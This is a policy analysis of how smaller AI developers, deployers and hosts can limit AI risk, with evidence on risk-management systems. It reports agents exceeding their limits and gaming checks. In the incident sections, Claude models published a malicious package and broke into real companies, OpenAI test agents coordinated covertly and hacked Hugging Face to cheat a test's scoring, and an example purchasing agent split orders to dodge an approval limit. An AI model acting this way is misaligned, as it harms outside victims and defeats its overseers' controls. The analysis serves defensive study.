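Some of these models sound like runaway systems. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists misaligned models' answers about what they would do if nobody controlled them. These include world domination and self-preservation. But the answers to a single question about their mission ranged from creating chaos to destroying all digital records, so the models do not appear to have a settled goal.

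*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) tested this consistency by putting 175 clear questions to each model 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, while the least consistent fine-tuned model averaged roughly 2.5. When the researchers repeatedly asked a model trained on insecure code who it was, its answers fell into five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

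A model like this misbehaves, but it lacks the lasting goal that a runaway system needs. Fine-tuning can also make it less competent; the insecure-code model scored 16 points lower on a mathematics test. It also doesn't become much more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Rao and colleagues saw little change in how their models handled openly harmful requests. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons changed less than any other behaviour, and no model's average shift exceeded 0.176.

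The incoherence is less reassuring for two reasons. First, Graham and colleagues trained models to give politically slanted answers about economics and found that adding harmless data restored the models' consistency. Companies usually train on mixed data, so their models may be more consistent than those in these experiments. Second, an agent's operator repeats the goal at every step, which could supply some of the persistence the model lacks. The experiments mostly scored answers to questions, so they don't show how a badly fine-tuned agent would behave over weeks of work.

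Models can misbehave as agents even when used as the frontier developer released them. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 staged scenarios to see whether they would act against their operators' interests. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 33.1% of cases on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62.1% of cases when the scenario gave it both a threat and an opportunity to act. Since unmodified models can misbehave, careful fine-tuning by other companies removes only part of the danger.

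Modifying a model would most plausibly cause a catastrophe by accident, if the changes damaged the model and a company gave it access to a vital system, such as the software that runs a power grid.

### Specialised biological tools

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict what a protein will do or to design a new one, for example for a medicine. University groups and small companies build many of them. A tool can be the best in the world at its task even if it can't hold a conversation, so scores for general ability are a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A small company owned the drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in the experiment described by Anderljung and colleagues.

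The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the policy research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined 57 leading tools and placed 13 in the group with the greatest potential for misuse. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and alter them. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of 375 biological models found that only 3% had any safeguards. These counts are more than a year old, and they concern what the tools might contribute to an attack, not actual attacks.

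The makers of such a tool can leave dangerous data out of its training, check who wants to use it, or keep its weights private. The developers of Evo 2, a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But they published the weights, and other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model further on the genomes of viruses that infect people. Leaving out dangerous data is therefore much more effective when the maker also controls access to the model.

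Making a weapon takes much more than a design. The user has to know what to ask for, recognise which designs might work, make the substance and deliver it. A supplier of synthetic DNA may also refuse the order. People who can do all this may not need the tool. General-purpose models could weaken this protection if they become able to operate specialised tools for a beginner. The risk would then depend on the developer of the general model as well as the maker of the tool.

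Biological design tools are an exception to the claim that the leading developers hold nearly all the dangerous capability, but only when people deliberately misuse them. Such a tool returns a sequence and stops. It has no goals and cannot resist anyone, so it could contribute to an AI system escaping human control only if a far more capable general-purpose system used it.

### How much depends on the smaller company's own choice

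Of these routes to catastrophe, modifying a model is the one that depends most on the smaller company. The company chooses the data, when to stop training and what to test, and if it prevents a failure, another company is unlikely to cause the same one. The original developer can help if it hosts the fine-tuned model, as OpenAI does, but it can't control what a company does with downloaded weights. Modification is also the least dangerous route, because the damage usually stays within one company's products and the models in the experiments were too inconsistent to pursue a goal for long.

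The makers of specialised biological tools decide what goes into the training data and who gets access, and no frontier developer has to be involved. Another team might build a similar tool from published research, so one maker's caution may only delay the risk. The delay could be longer than it would be for a language model, since fewer teams work on any particular biological task, but nobody has measured how much longer.

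Open-weight release comes last, even though the developer alone decides whether to publish. The consequences depend largely on its competitors, who would have made up for Moonshot's absence within 84 days. The developers of the strongest open-weight models could achieve much more by agreeing not to publish models above a set level of dangerous ability, because no competitor in the group would then fill the gap. The agreement would last only until another company could build such a model and chose to release it.

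## What can a company prevent if it only uses or hosts AI?

A deployer decides what a model can access, even though it has no say in how the developer trained the model. If a factory uses a purchasing agent, its managers can cap the agent's spending and log its orders. They can also choose which accounts the agent can log in to and which computers it can change. They can require a person's approval before it places a large order or does anything irreversible, such as deleting records. They can store the logs on a machine that the agent cannot alter, and have someone ready to cut off its access at any hour, since it works through nights and weekends.

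Only some of these controls depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction not to spend more than $500 works only if the agent follows it, whereas a bank card with a $500 limit works either way. Security engineers limit access in a similar way under the principle of least privilege, giving each program or person only the access the job requires. An agent that orders wire doesn't need the payroll password, and without it the agent would have to break into the payroll system before it could do any harm there.

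*Trust the Agent!?* (Iris, 2026), a blog post about the week's AI news, says that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an entire live environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed its employees for the mistake. If the account is right, requiring a person to approve deletions would probably have prevented the outage, even without improving the agent's judgment.

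### A test that reached the real internet

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of a failure that involved a smaller company, Irregular, which builds and helps run hacking tests for AI developers. The tests required Anthropic's Claude models to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

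Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to win one of these exercises by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. After trying several ways to find money for a phone number and failing, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

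Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all of this, and either company could have found the open connection by checking for it before the exercise. Anthropic also thinks that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner, and that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had made clear which systems it could attack.

Clearer instructions look like the least reliable of these remedies. In a later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise with stronger hints that it was on the real internet. The hints made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another exercise, went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A deployer usually can't tell in advance whether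 its model will heed such hints, which is a good reason to block the connection rather than rely on a well-written prompt.

The damage stayed small partly because PyPI's security system removed the package. At 15 systems an hour, the package would have reached 360 in a full day online, although automated scanners made some of the early downloads and the rate might well have changed. Claude also had no aim beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what it had done. But removing the package did not revoke the login details Claude already had, so a system with a lasting goal could have used them to continue.

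Irregular was not a typical deployer. It told models to attack things in its exercises, and the models ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. But an ordinary company could easily make the same mistake of believing that its agent can't reach something when it can.

Anthropic has disclosed three other cases from exercises built by the same partner. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

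Anthropic at first described the incidents as mostly operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A deployer would be unwise to rely on even the newer models alone to prevent harm.

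### The case for defending at the point of use

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences belong with the people and organisations that use AI or might be harmed by it. On misuse, they point out that a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests will either block honest customers or miss criminals who split the work into innocent-looking steps. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they deal with the attack itself, whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

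Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to misaligned systems. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its network is safer from a runaway AI system as well as from a criminal. They also expect companies to keep people in control of AI for commercial reasons, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

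The commercial argument is weaker when the harm falls on people outside the company. A company has much more reason to stop an agent from deleting the company's database than from attacking someone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, citing steamboats, mining and meatpacking as industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators penalised them for it. They also concede that an inconspicuous deployer might cause a catastrophe if its agent escaped and copied itself.

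In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare spreading defences across society with restricting who can have powerful AI. Restriction depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Defences spread across society would not all fail at once, but thousands of organisations would have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk because many are poorly defended, and they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there. They acknowledge that the American federal government has so far done little of this.

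One objection is that a system able to evade its developer could also evade a deployer. The developer employs specialists, can inspect the model's internals and can read its reasoning, while a deployer such as a dental practice has none of these advantages. The Delphi study raises a related doubt, that deployers act too late or on too small a scale. Monitoring by another AI is only a partial answer. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of the PyPI incident, those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed it, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened caught such behaviour reliably.

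### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best test of this objection so far began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off, to measure how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did instead. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

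Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. Over the following days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some reached the internet.

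About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could disguise a cheat as a proper solution. Their reasoning identified the attack as unethical and outside their task. The attack was also pointless, because most of them already had the right answer and OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to evade.

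The agents got in partly by using working login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and that a combination of these alerts revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about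 its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

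Other companies may detect a system that evades its developer. Hugging Face had no access to the model and far fewer resources than OpenAI, yet it detected the agents at least three days earlier. One likely reason is that OpenAI's staff expected odd behaviour from agents in a hacking test, whereas Hugging Face only had to recognise an intruder.

But detecting the intrusion did not prevent it, and it is unclear how much Hugging Face's response helped to end it. Wijk and his colleagues found that activity fell sharply from July 12, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators they had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them fool the scoring. A deployer can give every agent a fixed running time, though this would not limit a runaway system that controlled its own computers. A deployer can also give agents an acceptable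 way to report that a task is impossible, which might have removed much of the motive here.

Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own powerful computers, so the case also doesn't show that an ordinary company would have done as well. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by late July hadn't noticed anything.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some of the same researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers therefore also have to make models that are less likely to try to break out. OpenAI says the safeguards in its released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This is somewhat reassuring for deployers, but not for anyone whose systems a developer's unreleased model might attack.

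### Defenders need capable models too

Hugging Face also used AI to work out what the intruders had done. Its own agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, separated real damage from decoys and listed the stolen credentials. The company estimates this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. CAISI had found that this model would write attacks when testers stated no malicious purpose. That permissiveness makes the model risky in criminals' hands, but it also made it useful to Hugging Face as a victim. Hugging Face now advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over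 the refusals led Nvidia, the chipmaker, to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share defensive tools.

The effect of mid-tier developers on risk is harder to judge because withholding a strong open-weight model keeps it from both attackers and defenders. Frontier developers could reduce this tradeoff by giving verified security teams access to models that will handle attack records, but a small company would need that access before an attack begins.

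### What hosts can check

Hosts matter because an AI system can use their customers' applications and accounts in an attack without breaking into the host's own systems. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left an application open to the internet without a login. OpenAI's agents took it over and launched part of the attack from there. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. From July 9 to 13, the agents also used someone's account on another company's storage service to store tools and stolen credentials. An AI system can use even an account or application that looks too unimportant to protect as a base.

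Cloud companies could check who their customers are before renting them computers. Similar checks delayed Claude in the PyPI case but didn't stop it. Claude needed a phone number and failed to get the money to buy one, but it got through because one email provider required less than the others. If an AI system can try every provider, the protection these checks give depends largely on the least demanding one.

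Sign-up checks also don't stop an AI system from taking over real customers' accounts. To catch this, a host has to look for changes in behaviour, such as a small application suddenly contacting hundreds of outside services, and be able to suspend the account quickly. It can also search for credentials that its users have published by mistake. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had searched its public datasets for credentials and cancelled any it found, the agents would have had to find another way in.

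These measures could matter more against a system trying to copy itself. Good checks at the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power would deny it much of the supply of suitable machines. The remaining machines could still run many copies, so hosts would also need to warn one another about customers they reject. Monitoring also has a drawback, since customers have good reasons not to want a cloud company reading their data. A host could instead watch only payments and network traffic, but it would then be harder to tell a runaway agent from a busy legitimate one.

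The value of protecting a company from attack depends on what the company runs. Better security at a dental practice protects patients' records and denies an AI system a few computers it could operate from. An electricity company that improves its security might directly prevent a catastrophe, whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI system from a frontier laboratory.

### What companies know about the agents they buy

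To choose sensible limits, a company needs to know how an agent behaves when it can use tools, but most suppliers publish little about this. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agent products, using information available through 2025. It included only products from developers valued at more than $1 billion, so it omits many smaller suppliers.

The AI Agent Index found that 25 of 30 products disclosed no results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 products with the most autonomy, only four had published any safety tests of the agent itself, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company may test a product without publishing the results, so these figures only measure what a buyer can find out. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) concludes that buyers have to rely on general claims about the underlying model.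 Those claims may not cover what happens when another company gives the model memory, tools and a customer's passwords.

The products also depend on very few models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, outside China, almost all of them use OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of dependence to the dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could spread through computers around the world because so many ran Windows. A deployer can prepare for a flaw in a shared model by limiting what its agents can access.

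Deployers also affect how independently an agent works. The AI Agent Index rates autonomy from 1 to 5, where 5 means the least human involvement. It typically rated business products 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent, and 3 to 5 once the agent was in use. So the shift from close supervision to near-independence happens partly inside the customer's company, where the developer may see little of it.

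The index raises the concern that no single company is clearly responsible when one trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company controls. Under that rule, the developer would answer for the model's tendencies and the deployer for the permissions it granted. Governments have not done much to support this division. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risk by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do.

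### Pressure on developers, and warnings to everyone else

Customers can also influence how developers behave. A bank could refuse to buy an agent without published safety tests, or require its supplier by contract to report serious incidents. Since most agents depend on three families of models, demands made of many different suppliers would eventually reach the same three developers. One small company doesn't have this leverage, but an industry association or a public purchasing body might. But buyers mostly ask about harm to themselves. A bank will want proof that an agent won't leak its customers' data, and may not think to ask whether the developer's next model could escape its test environment.

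Developers can also put pressure on smaller companies. After the incidents in its hacking tests, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Requirements like these can make a small company adopt a precaution it would not have thought of, and they apply to the few small companies whose mistakes matter most.

Incident reports have already had a larger effect than either kind of pressure. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, and details of its investigation helped OpenAI confirm on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement the next day prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23, and it suspended its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It found a fourth, from January, while preparing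 records for METR in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Neither Anthropic nor the victims it had contacted had known about the break-ins before Anthropic looked for them.

A report can also lead to a fix that protects everyone who uses the software. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind OpenAI's shared internal service, about the flaws the agents had discovered, and helped it test the fixes. JFrog's other customers could then install the fixes without having been attacked first.

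Most small companies will never have an incident as informative as Hugging Face's, and a company that has a near miss worth reporting may not know whom to tell. Fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A company that reports a failure also risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to others, so companies will probably report too little if reporting is voluntary. Narayanan and Kapoor favour mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, and expect both to help whether AI is an ordinary technology or something much harder to control.

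## Do risk management systems make companies less likely to cause harm?

A spending limit on an AI agent protects a factory only if somebody sets it, keeps it in place when the agent gets a new login, and notices if it stops working. In theory, a risk management system makes these steps routine, so that people keep doing them through busy weeks and staff changes. The case for precautions by small and mid-tier companies assumes that such systems work in practice. Researchers have tested that assumption far more thoroughly in factories than in AI.

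### Two general standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies can use it if they wish, and nobody certifies the result. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the company decides who is responsible for AI risks and sets its rules.
- Map: it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
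- Measure: it tests for those risks and tracks them.
- Manage: it decides which risks to act on, acts, and keeps watching.

The functions have 72 subcategories, but NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the actions "do not constitute a checklist", so a company can choose the ones it needs. In 2024, NIST added a supplement on generative AI with 12 areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. NIST is now revising the main framework.

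A company can have its AI management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the process. The company repeatedly plans its procedures, follows them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. It must assess its AI risks and, for systems that could seriously affect people, the likely impact on them. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must record why it adopted or left out each one. An accredited auditor then examines the whole system. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a further audit every year.

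The auditor certifies the company's procedures rather than its AI systems. Dhiman points out that under ISO/IEC 42001, which risks are unacceptable depends on the company's circumstances, its contracts and the law. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, notes that the standard doesn't list the technical ways AI can fail. A company could therefore earn a certificate with a well-maintained list of risks that omits a runaway AI system. NIST's framework names seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. A runaway system would clearly be neither safe nor secure, but the company has to make that connection itself.

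### One purchasing agent, step by step

Suppose a 50-person company that makes wire shelving wants an AI agent to buy its steel wire. The company follows NIST's four functions and adds the yearly check that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Some of these steps could help stop a runaway system, but others only protect privacy or prevent bias.

| Step | What the company does | Runaway system | Privacy or bias |
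|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Makes the operations manager responsible for the agent, with authority to switch it off at once | Yes | A little |
| Govern | Forbids staff to give the agent new logins without her approval | Yes | Yes |
| Map | Lists the people whose personal details the agent will see | No | Yes |
| Map | Works out what the agent might do if it pursued cheap wire and nothing else | Yes | No |
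| Measure | Replays last year's orders to see whether the agent unfairly passes over some suppliers | No | Yes |
| Measure | Gives the agent an impossible target in a test, to see whether it breaks the rules | Yes | No |
| Manage | Sets a spending limit, keeps a log and arranges a way to cut off access | Yes | A little |
| Manage | Deletes suppliers' personal details after a year | No | Yes |
| Check and correct | Repeats the tests when the developer updates the model, and has someone from another team review the log | Yes | Yes |

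In the test, the manager tells the agent to find wire at 20% below the market price. The agent finds a bargain at $1,800, but any order above $500 needs her approval. It splits the purchase into four orders of $450 and approves them all itself. The manager then replaces the per-order limit with a weekly limit.

Six months later, the colleague who reviews the log finds that someone has given the agent the password to the company's cloud account so that it can file invoices. The agent could also have used that password to rent computers. The manager revokes the agent's access. Nobody at the company was thinking about runaway AI, because reviewing access is routine. Routines that a company adopted for other reasons can therefore provide some protection against extreme failures.

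By contrast, a company will include the rows on cheap wire and the impossible target only if somebody there thinks of them. A company that starts from familiar worries about AI will mostly work on privacy and bias.

A risk management system is easier to set up for a company that already has a similar one. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK prepared an AI assistant for ISO/IEC 42001 by building on its existing systems for information security, quality, and health and safety. Many 50-person companies have none of these systems.

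### Thresholds for developers

Some developers of general-purpose models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which tie precautions to what a model can do. The developer chooses a danger, such as help with biological weapons, describes the level of ability at which it would become serious, and decides in advance which safeguards that level requires. It then tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards, or else withholds the model or stops developing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, calls these promises if-then commitments. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they strengthened their safeguards.

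Mid-tier developers have published frameworks too. Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers loss of control and says it will not deploy a model it rates as high risk. The start-up Magic covers autonomous replication and uses benchmark scores to decide when to test for dangerous abilities. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malicious use and harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code, but its list of risks does not include loss of control.

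These frameworks deal with runaway systems more directly than the general standards do. They are of little use to deployers, which can seldom find out what a model could do without its safeguards. Another weakness is that some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models already pose. A mid-tier developer four months behind a leader could use this test to justify almost any release, because the leader already sells an equally capable model. The argument is especially weak for open weights, because the follower cannot withdraw them once released, while the leader can still withdraw its own model.

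### Looking for fewer AI incidents

No published study appears to compare the number of AI incidents at companies with and without a risk management system. The *International AI Safety Report* identifies a gap in the evidence on how much precautions reduce AI risks in real-world settings, and calls for more research on small and medium-sized companies. It also says the new legal requirements are too recent to show much effect on risk.

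*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the study closest to the subject. It examined incidents recorded between 2020 and 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In 77.1% of cases, it found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. This doesn't show that monitoring prevents failures, because the study covered only systems that had failed. If 77% of the systems that worked well also went unmonitored, monitoring would have made no difference. Public accounts of incidents may also leave out monitoring that did take place.

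Several business surveys report a link. BCG's *Responsible AI Is About More than Avoiding Risk* reports that companies that expanded their responsible-AI programmes before expanding their use of AI had nearly 30% fewer AI failures. In an Infosys survey, the most advanced companies had 39% lower financial losses from AI and incidents that were 18% less severe, according to CIO&Leader's *Only 2% of Enterprises Meet Responsible AI Standards*. An EY survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries found far fewer risks at companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Push for responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*.

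These surveys are weak evidence because executives were describing their own companies and the firms that ran the surveys sell services in this field. Above all, a company that invests in responsible AI probably also has better engineers, more money and more cautious managers, any of which could reduce failures. *CORTEX* cites two studies of companies that adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but they report benefits to resilience, reputation and customer trust, and a company's reputation can improve without its AI becoming safer.

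### Evidence from workplace safety

Workplace safety is easier to study because companies have had to record injuries for decades. But simple comparisons of inspected and uninspected companies are also misleading, because inspectors often go to workplaces where something has already gone wrong. Inspected companies can then look more dangerous even if inspections help. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can produce "highly inaccurate results".

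California's safety regulator chose some companies for inspection at random, which let researchers estimate the effect of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injury rates fall by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fall by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

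The study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not know exactly which companies had been in the draw. They had to build a comparison group from uninspected companies in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its evidence as moderate for this reason. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable. The study also covered small companies, since the comparison group included firms with only ten employees.

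In an inspection, unlike a risk management system, an outsider looks for hazards and can impose penalties. OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001, is much closer to ISO/IEC 42001. It required certain procedures but no particular result, and companies that adopted it could be certified.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined safety management certifications from 1995 to 2016 alongside American injury records. They found that companies with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

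In an invented example, careful companies have 8 injuries per 100 workers before certification and 6.4 afterwards, while other companies have 10 throughout. Someone who compared only the later figures would find 36% fewer injuries at the certified companies and might credit certification with the whole difference. But certification reduced injuries by only 20%, and the rest of the gap was already there. The surveys of AI failures cannot separate an effect like this from earlier differences between companies.

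Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A company might seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. Certification also doesn't always seem to help. In six Iranian companies, three of them certified to OHSAS 18001, injury rates were no lower in the certified years, though such a small sample could easily miss a 20% reduction.

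### Evidence from cybersecurity

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, is probably the closest parallel for small companies that use AI. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. A company assesses itself and an outside body checks its answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's computers.

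Reported effects are much larger in cybersecurity than in workplace safety. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The UK government later said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. These figures don't prove that the scheme works, though the government said the second did, because neither comparison appears to have adjusted for how careful the organisations were before they joined. Many certified organisations told Pye Tait that they would probably have adopted the scheme's controls anyway.

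Self-selection matters less in a case described by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A large British wealth-management company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus certification, and security incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company made the request, the careful businesses were not simply volunteering. But there was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how far incidents would have fallen anyway.

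Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that had held a certificate and 516 that never had, but did not measure how many attacks the scheme prevented. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them from common threats. This is weak evidence, because organisations without a certificate also felt confident about their security. Some certified companies discovered weaknesses only while getting certified, which suggests that a company's confidence is a poor guide to its safety.

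A better reason to think the scheme works is that its controls block particular kinds of attack. In a 2015 technical study cited by Pye Tait, the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities examined that attackers could exploit over the internet, and none were dealt with without the controls. Certification very likely has some effect, even if it is much smaller than the insurance figures suggest.

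Cyber Essentials also requires specific controls, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 mostly lets the company choose its own. Pye Tait's survey shows this difference. Of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. For a small company with no specialists, a short list of required controls for AI agents might therefore achieve more than a general standard. The list could include a spending limit that the agent cannot change and a ban on shared passwords.

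### Requiring companies to report

Governments can also require companies to disclose a harm and let them decide what to do about it. From 2013, the United Kingdom made its listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but did not require them to cut emissions. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that these companies then reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Much of the information was already public but scattered across records of individual plants, and combining it into one figure per company seems to have increased the pressure to improve.

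The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a reduction of about 16% after the same law, using companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates. The 8% figure is more reliable because it comes from plant emissions that independent verifiers had checked.

AI risks would be harder to handle this way. Investors can see whether a company's emissions have fallen in tonnes, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a company's agents came to causing a disaster. A government could require companies to report something countable, such as how often an agent exceeded its permissions, but companies that monitored their agents carefully would then look worse than those that didn't.

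### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

Researchers can measure the effect of safety systems on injuries because injuries are common. Suppose one company in 1,000 has a serious AI failure each year, and a risk management system would reduce that rate by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual level of statistical confidence, a researcher would have to follow about 350,000 companies with the system and 350,000 without it for a year. If the failure were a catastrophe with a yearly chance of one in 100 million per company, each group would need about 35 billion companies. No study will measure that effect directly, so the argument that these systems prevent catastrophes depends on whether small and large failures have similar causes.

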